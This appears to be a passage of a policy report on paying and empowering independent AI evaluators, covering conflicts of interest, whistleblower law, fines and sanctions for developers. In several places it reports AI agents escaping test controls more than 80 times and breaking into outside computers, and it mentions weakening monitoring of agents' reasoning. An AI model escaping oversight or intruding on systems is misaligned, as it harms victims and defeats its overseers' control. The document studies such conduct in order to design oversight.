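### Accountants and aircraft

In financial audit, companies still choose and pay their own auditors, as they did in Gujarat, where the arrangement failed, but with more supervision. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. In 2002 a US Senate subcommittee that investigated the collapse faulted Enron's board for failing to ensure that the auditor was independent.

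Congress responded that year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created a nonprofit body to decide who may audit public companies and to investigate and fine auditors. It also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

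The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board at least lets the public see how well auditors do their work. Its staff reported in 2024 that in 46% of the audits they had inspected the previous year, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits may be lower. There is no comparable figure from before the board was created in 2002 to show whether auditing has improved. Nobody produces a similar figure for AI evaluators.

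Aircraft certification went further and let the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of Boeing's staff to act on its behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In its final report in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticised the conflicts of interest in this arrangement. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

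A government could delegate AI safety checks for much the same reason the FAA delegates, since the people who best understand a frontier model work for its developer. Congress kept the FAA's delegation after the crashes but gave the FAA more control over which employees may act on the agency's behalf. A government that relied on developers' safety staff could copy that rule, although the developer would still decide their pay and promotion.

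### A small field

Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. Their funding is growing quickly. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, CNBC reported, and in August 2026 it announced $71 million in commitments, which it plans to spend on risk assessments and incident investigations, among other things. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million. These organisations are still tiny compared with developers that have thousands of employees and tens of billions of dollars.

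METR takes no money from AI companies or their employees, but it uses their models for free and has disclosed other ties to them. It shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. David Sacks has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

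Some personal ties between auditors and developers are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Friendships don't prove bias, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports. But METR has also described how its relationships with developers shaped its reports, which is good evidence that refusing developers' money doesn't remove the pressure on auditors.

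Evaluators also have little power to insist on enough notice or testing time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra for five business days before release and got four, although the standard it follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the rush on the companies, which he said "have all the bargaining power". More donations would help SecureBio hire biologists, but they would not have given it more time to test Astra.

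### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the AI business of the large consulting firm Accenture. Faculty is to test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest $1 billion or more over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture described the purpose of the money more broadly as AI safety, so it is unclear how much will pay for evaluators.

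Anthropic is funding Accenture's contribution directly, citing the urgency of the work. It said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

The best argument for choosing Accenture is its capacity. It has about 799,000 people and annual revenue of around $70 billion, and Faculty has already tested models for leading developers. No nonprofit could expand as fast. Anthropic also said it would appoint other evaluators and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. METR's team followed in October.

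Anthropic and Accenture were already in business together, however. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture that would train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). The companies also planned to sell a joint product to chief information officers. This is a more serious conflict of interest than an evaluation fee. A fixed fee is the same whatever the evaluator finds, but a finding that Claude is unsafe could make it harder for Accenture to sell services built on Claude.

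When NPR asked for comment, Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that do not mention the possible conflict. Serving about 9,000 clients does not guarantee that Accenture would be willing to upset one of them. Andersen failed to stay independent of Enron, even though Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue.

Other big firms would have a similar problem. Deloitte is making Claude available to more than 470,000 people and certifying 15,000 of them to use it, according to Anthropic, while PwC is training and certifying 30,000 of its staff. A strict ban on commercial ties would therefore exclude some of the most experienced auditing firms. The rule for accountants may be a better model, since it makes a firm choose between auditing a client and selling it certain other services. Under a similar rule, Accenture could evaluate Anthropic if it gave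 up their joint business.

### The evaluators' conditions

In September, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers signed the AI Evaluator Forum's public letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which came out on the day of the Accenture announcement. The letter asks every frontier developer to admit outside evaluators to examine its models, any significant incidents of real-world harm, and its practices in training, oversight and deployment.

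Under the letter, an independent evaluator must have full editorial control and must disclose and reduce its conflicts of interest. No frontier developer may own or govern it. It may not have "other significant commercial business" with these companies, or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* compared the rule on commercial business with Accenture's partnership with Anthropic, and on any natural reading Accenture doesn't meet that rule.

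The letter's test of independence is less strict about fees. It lets a developer choose and pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. This would rule out deals that tie the fee to a favorable result, but the prospect of another contract often corrupts auditors, even when nobody has promised it in writing.

The signatories also want each developer to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. This is a sensible substitute for Gujarat's repeat readings when there is no agreed measure, because readers can learn a lot from two competent teams that saw the same evidence and reached different conclusions.

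Evaluators should also be open about their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they accepted. Even the organisations that wrote this standard can't always insist on it. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the Forum, is head of governance at Transluce, which agreed two months later not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may reasonably have decided that limited access was better than none.

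### Five ways to pay

A payment system has to protect independence, attract skilled people, produce enough auditors and cost an acceptable amount.

| Arrangement | Independence | Skill | Capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays | Weak if it also chooses the auditor | High, since developers can afford specialists | Can grow fastest | Small for a large developer |
| Philanthropy pays | No fee to protect, but access still needs the developer's consent | High in the subjects donors care about | Limited by donations | Nothing for developers or taxpayers |
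| A levy funds a pool | Strong if the pool also chooses the auditor | Depends on who makes the choice | Steady enough to support long-term hiring | Perhaps $10 million to $50 million per large developer |
| The government assigns | Strong against developers, weaker against politicians | Uneven, though officials can use classified information | Limited by public budgets and salaries unless a levy pays | Falls on taxpayers or on the companies |
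| Insurers require | Fair for losses they would have to cover | Little experience of frontier AI | Could become large | Paid through premiums |

A developer could pay its auditor without much harm if it couldn't use the money as a threat. It could sign a multi-year contract, pay a fixed fee in advance and give up the right to end the contract because of a bad report. Credit-rating agencies agreed to upfront payment in a 2008 settlement with New York's attorney general. Payment in advance protects the current report from financial pressure, but an auditor who wants the contract renewed still has to please the client eventually.

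Donations avoid that problem and have produced some of the best outside work so far. But donors decide which risks get attention, and they can lose interest. A field that depends on a few large donors may also end up with very few evaluators. AFP reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight.

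A plan in Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. Each of the top companies would contribute $10 million to $50 million, or about 0.05% of its capital spending, which is close to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Five developers paying the minimum would raise $50 million, enough for 50 audits at $1 million each, which is roughly the starting price of an AAL-2 (moderate assurance) audit.

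Developers' payments into the fund would have to be compulsory. If a developer could leave after a harsh report, the fund's managers would worry about offending it, much as a single auditor worries about losing a client. The developers also shouldn't control the fund's board, or they would be choosing their auditors together.

Having the government assign auditors would most closely match the Gujarat experiment. Officials could draw auditors at random from a list of qualified teams, which would give both developers and politicians less influence over the choice. The main danger is political interference with the list or the audits, as when the US government blocked the UK AI Security Institute's early access to American models. An assignment office with a fixed budget and published rules would be harder to pressure than one that needs a minister's approval for each audit.

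Insurers have a different motive for accuracy, because a lenient inspection can cost them money. Companies that insured steam boilers in the nineteenth century inspected them for the same reason. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification that would eventually attract insurers.

Insurance works less well for catastrophes, because an insurer pays for losses only up to the limit of its policy. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, and its policy pays at most $100 million. A $2 million inspection that halved the chance would save society an average of $50 million a year but would save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't ask for it. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, and there are no such records for the worst accidents that AI might cause.

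A compulsory levy, with a public body assigning the assessors, looks best for the gravest risks. The levy would provide steady funding, and developers could neither choose their assessors nor punish them. A developer should still be able to object to an assessor with a specific conflict of interest, such as a job offer from a rival. Until there are more assessors, the body would have to make some assignments by judgement instead of by lot, and it might need staff from large consulting firms. Accenture could supply people to assess developers with which it has no major business, but that would exclude Anthropic and probably OpenAI, because Accenture announced similar partnerships with both in the same month.

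## How could a duty to open up be enforced?

A duty to open up can fail at any of several steps. A public body can send assessors only to models it knows about. Once officials have found a model, they need evidence of what the developer did, a rule it broke, and a penalty large enough to matter. If the developer is abroad, they also need a way to reach it.

### Finding a model that nobody has announced

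Released models are easy to find because developers have to tell customers about them to sell them, and anyone with an account can then test them. Evidence of an unreleased model exists mainly in the company's data centres, its logs and its staff's memories, so outsiders may not notice the model until it breaks into their computers.

American law requires little disclosure of which models are in training. An order that President Biden signed in 2023 made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to register a model when training starts. From January 2027, a large developer must file a yearly disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in Illinois. State law requires the statement to give the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but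 doesn't require it to list the company's models. The state's emergency management agency decides what else goes on the form, so it could probably ask for a list of models in training without a new law.

Cloud providers could supply some of the missing information, because training a frontier model takes so much computing. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would keep 20,000 chips busy for about 145 days. A start-up that rented that many would stand out in its provider's records. A developer with a million of the same chips could finish the run in three days, which would be hard to distinguish from its ordinary work. If it owned its data centres, no outside provider would have any records of the run.

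Auditors who track all of a company's computing, as Brundage and colleagues propose for high-assurance audits, would therefore need very accurate accounts. If the developer with a million chips could explain 95% of its computing, the remaining 5% would be enough to train a model above the threshold in about two months.

Incident reports can also reveal an unreleased model. Under the law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's reporting form must cover whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, and members of the public can file reports too. A victim such as Hugging Face could therefore alert the state before the developer did. But the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports, and a victim often doesn't know whose model attacked it.

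### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can reveal what computing records can't, such as what an unreleased model is for and whether anyone is monitoring it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

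The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts by Korbak, METR's main contact during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

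Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. In an open letter reported by Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that the remaining staff would learn not to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

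OpenAI gives a very different account. In a statement of 9 October, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the investigation also uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns and said it forgives employees' good-faith mistakes. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

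Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what it says the researchers did. The two accounts may also overlap, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator something the evaluator needed. The dispute would then be about whether the rule was reasonable and whether the company applied it equally. Either way, an employee who learns that a monitor is switched off now has more reason to keep quiet.

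### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against "covered employees" for disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected only if they disclose the information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

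An outside evaluator isn't on that list, so this part of the law would probably not help the three researchers if they lost their jobs only for what they told METR. But OpenAI could not lawfully dismiss Korbak for his warnings inside the company if he gave them to a manager and they met the law's standard of danger.

The rules of proof favour the employee. He would only have to show that his protected warnings more likely than not contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A court could order temporary relief during the case and would have to consider the chilling effect on his colleagues. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, points out that employees can bring such cases themselves and recover legal fees. A lawsuit could therefore force OpenAI to produce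 the evidence it has kept private.

These rules do not protect contractors, such as those who used Anthropic's models without the biological-weapons filters. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Employees outside the safety teams can still rely on an older California law that protects people who report violations to the government or their superiors.

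Illinois has copied California's list of recipients but added a sentence to its general whistleblower law. From January 2027, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing a violation of the state's AI act in good faith. The sentence doesn't limit who can receive the disclosure, so an employee could argue that it covers disclosures to an outside auditor. New York's act has no such protection. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. California could remove much of the uncertainty by adding qualified outside evaluators to its list.

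### Getting evidence and proving a breach

SB 53 gives officials no right of inspection, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can use his office's investigative powers. He subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November, the day the company signed its agreements with four outside assessors. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The company reported these cases itself, and they are not confirmed cyberattacks. It is also unclear whether it disclosed them because of the subpoena. Still, the number suggests that officials can learn a lot once a company has to take their questions seriously.

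Evidence may disappear before anyone asks for it. OpenAI's security team, for example, wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt a server. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of their published documents, but not their test transcripts or monitoring logs. A duty to preserve logs for a year or two would be a small burden compared with the value of the investigations it would make possible.

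Officials must then connect the evidence to a rule. SB 53 punishes a large developer for failing to publish a required document, misleading the public, failing to report an incident or not following its own framework. It can be hard to show that a developer broke its framework, because frameworks are often ambiguous. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI, which had written the framework, replied that it had complied because it read the text as requiring those safeguards only when such a model could also work on its own for long periods.

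The state can also sue under laws much older than SB 53, as Bonta's case shows. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither requires the state to show a catastrophic risk, so both are easier to use than SB 53 against the break-ins of 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

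Much of the case may depend on whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company called the attack a "warning shot", which implies that it revealed something new. Bonta calls it entirely foreseeable. OpenAI's own timeline supports his claim, because its staff had noticed warning signs in late May. OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major developer had identified. This may be a fair complaint, but it also suggests that the danger was well known.

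The complaint also alleges that nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because the company has not been transparent, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI points to the detailed reports it has published. Still, it is telling that California's attorney general could make this allegation more than ten months after SB 53 took effect.

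No court had ruled on the case when it was reported in November, and the other public efforts are at an earlier stage. In August several state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said that the company had "released" the model behind the attack, although the agents were running in an internal test. The mistake matters because many legal duties begin at release. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is investigating several AI companies. An investigation doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. The European Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months by early December, and a case that began with a request for documents could easily take longer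 than that to reach a fine.

### What a breach costs

The three American state laws set much lower maximum fines than the EU's.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who can impose or seek it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, through a court |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general, through a court |
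| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same as New York, plus $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | Attorney general, through a court; the emergency management agency for the daily fine |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

Legislators cut the American fines considerably. SB 53's maximum was once $10 million. The original RAISE Act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The fines apply only to large developers. SB 53 forbids smaller frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but it sets no fine for those that do.

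If a developer cared only about money, a fine would deter it when

chance of detection × fine > gain from the breach

A hypothetical developer with revenue of $70 billion a year takes in about $190 million a day. With a 20% chance of detection, a $1 million fine would cost it $200,000 on average, or about a minute and a half of revenue. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $2.1 billion, or about 11 days' revenue, and would cost $420 million on average at the same chance of detection.

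A developer can gain a lot by breaking the rules. In the earlier example, a four-week delay for outside testing cost a developer $140 million. If the law required the tests and the developer had a 20% chance of getting caught skipping them, the fine would have to exceed $700 million to make skipping them unprofitable. A $1 million fine wouldn't be enough even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum fine would deter this company at a 7% chance of detection.

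These figures are only illustrations. Nobody knows the real chance of detection, revenue isn't profit, and regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. A court might also count one course of conduct as many violations, and a company publicly found to have lied could lose far more money through lost customers and lawsuits than through the fine.

Small fines work better against breaches that are hard to hide. A developer that skips its yearly audit in Illinois will have no audit summary to publish, so the state should notice. The first fine is $1 million, roughly the starting price of a moderate-assurance audit, and later fines are $3 million. Fines of that size may be enough to make a developer hire an auditor, but they are much too small to make it show the auditor something that could delay a valuable model.

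The penalties sought in California's lawsuit have the same weakness. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 reported cases as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The state's other demands are a larger threat to OpenAI. They include an order to change its practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct.

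### Stronger sanctions

An order to withhold a model can cost a developer much more than a fine. If a new model brought in a tenth of the invented company's revenue, a month off the market would cost about $575 million. The EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer if it refuses. SB 53 doesn't provide this power. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, according to Tam, but none has become law.

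Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. If "deployment" means release, as it does in SB 53, such an order would not cover internal tests. An order that covered internal use would address the danger earlier, but officials would need someone inside the company to check that the company had obeyed. Mistaken orders would also be damaging, so developers should have a quick way to challenge them in court.

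Personal liability penalizes the people who make the decisions, whereas shareholders usually bear the cost of a company's fine. Florida has sued Sam Altman as well as OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, including children (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Lawmakers could extend personal liability to denying assessors access, which is not at issue in that case. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and punishes those who knowingly certify false ones. An AI law could require a named executive to certify that assessors received everything they were entitled to see.

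Holding executives liable might lead them to avoid bad news to protect themselves, and good people might refuse the job of head of safety. Limiting liability to knowing deception and deliberate obstruction would reduce both problems. An executive who honestly misjudged a model's risk could then let an assessor in without fear of being held liable.

Governments can also stop buying from a developer that refuses access. If public contracts made up 2% of the invented company's revenue, it could lose $1.4 billion a year. This needs no new regulator, because a government can write the access requirement into the contract. But an agency that depends on a model may be reluctant to give it up, and a developer with few public customers would have little to lose. Federal contracts can also weaken state rules, since SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

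An order that limits use of the model until the assessor gets access seems the best of these sanctions for a refusal to open up. It becomes more expensive for the developer each day the refusal continues, and it ends when the developer complies. A large fine is better suited to a breach that the developer can no longer undo.

### Developers abroad

Any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois is subject to that state's laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and that includes practically every major developer in the world.

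Collecting a fine is harder than claiming jurisdiction. A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek may have no staff or property in Illinois, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce an Illinois penalty. The EU is somewhat better placed, because a foreign company must generally appoint a representative there before it offers a general-purpose model, and the Commission can threaten to restrict the company's access to a large market. That threat is weaker if the company has already published the model's weights, since nobody can recall every copy.

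A duty to open up is hardest to enforce when the developer is abroad and hasn't released its model. If the developer has no users, staff or computers in a US state or the EU, the laws there apply to it barely or not at all. Its agents could still break into computers anywhere, as OpenAI's did in Australia. OpenAI is in California, and Bonta's complaint includes that intrusion. A victim of a Chinese developer might find no prosecutor in China willing to bring a similar complaint.

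The United States also has leverage over Chinese developers because they want American chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let them rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries' data centres. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. A government could go further and allow companies to buy or rent the chips only if they give assessors access.

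Location checks show where a chip is but not what it is being used to train, so they can support inspections but can't replace them. The developer's government would probably also suspect American inspectors of spying. An agreement by both countries to admit inspectors they both accept would be more realistic, but none exists, and it would need something close to the highest assurance level.

### After a bad or inconclusive audit

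In Illinois, an auditor must say whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The law sets no separate consequence for a bad report, and the developer doesn't have to follow the recommendations or stop using a model.

An unfavorable audit report still has some legal force. Failing to follow a framework is a violation, so the report may give the attorney general most of the evidence needed for a case. A developer that repeats a safety claim that its auditor has rejected will also struggle to argue that it spoke in good faith. But this legal risk gives the developer a strong reason to prefer a lenient auditor, so it matters who appoints the auditor.

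A better law would match the response to the finding. If the auditor found missing records, the developer might get 30 days to correct them. If a filter or monitor was off, the developer should immediately switch it on or stop the affected use. It should also search the logs for harm and have the auditor check the repair. If the auditor found evidence that a model could cause severe harm despite its present safeguards, the regulator should be able to limit both internal use and release until a second team had reviewed the evidence. The developer could publish its objections in each case, but this would not suspend the order.

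When an audit is inconclusive because the developer withheld evidence, a separate rule is needed. If a full audit would reveal a fault that costs $100 million to fix, and refusing access costs $1 million, the company saves $99 million by refusing. The law should therefore treat a refusal at least as severely as the worst finding that the missing evidence might have supported. The EU comes closest, since its AI Act sets the same 3% maximum fine for withholding documents or access as for breaking its other rules for general-purpose models.

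Financial regulation has a similar rule. An accountant who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion on a company's accounts, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept accounts without an opinion. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is much weaker. According to thezvi, Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess. Readers will therefore know about the gaps, but OpenAI faces no set consequence for leaving them.

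The other possible reason is that the developer cooperated fully but the science was not good enough. Punishing the company would then be unfair, but it would be reckless to treat the result as a pass. The regulator could allow the uses for which the evidence was sufficient, restrict the rest and set a date for another test. For example, when UK AISI received a wrongly configured copy of GPT-5.5's final safeguards, this rule would have let OpenAI release the model for ordinary work while restricting the most dangerous cyber capabilities to vetted users. The institute could then have tested the correct copy, and OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to supply it quickly.
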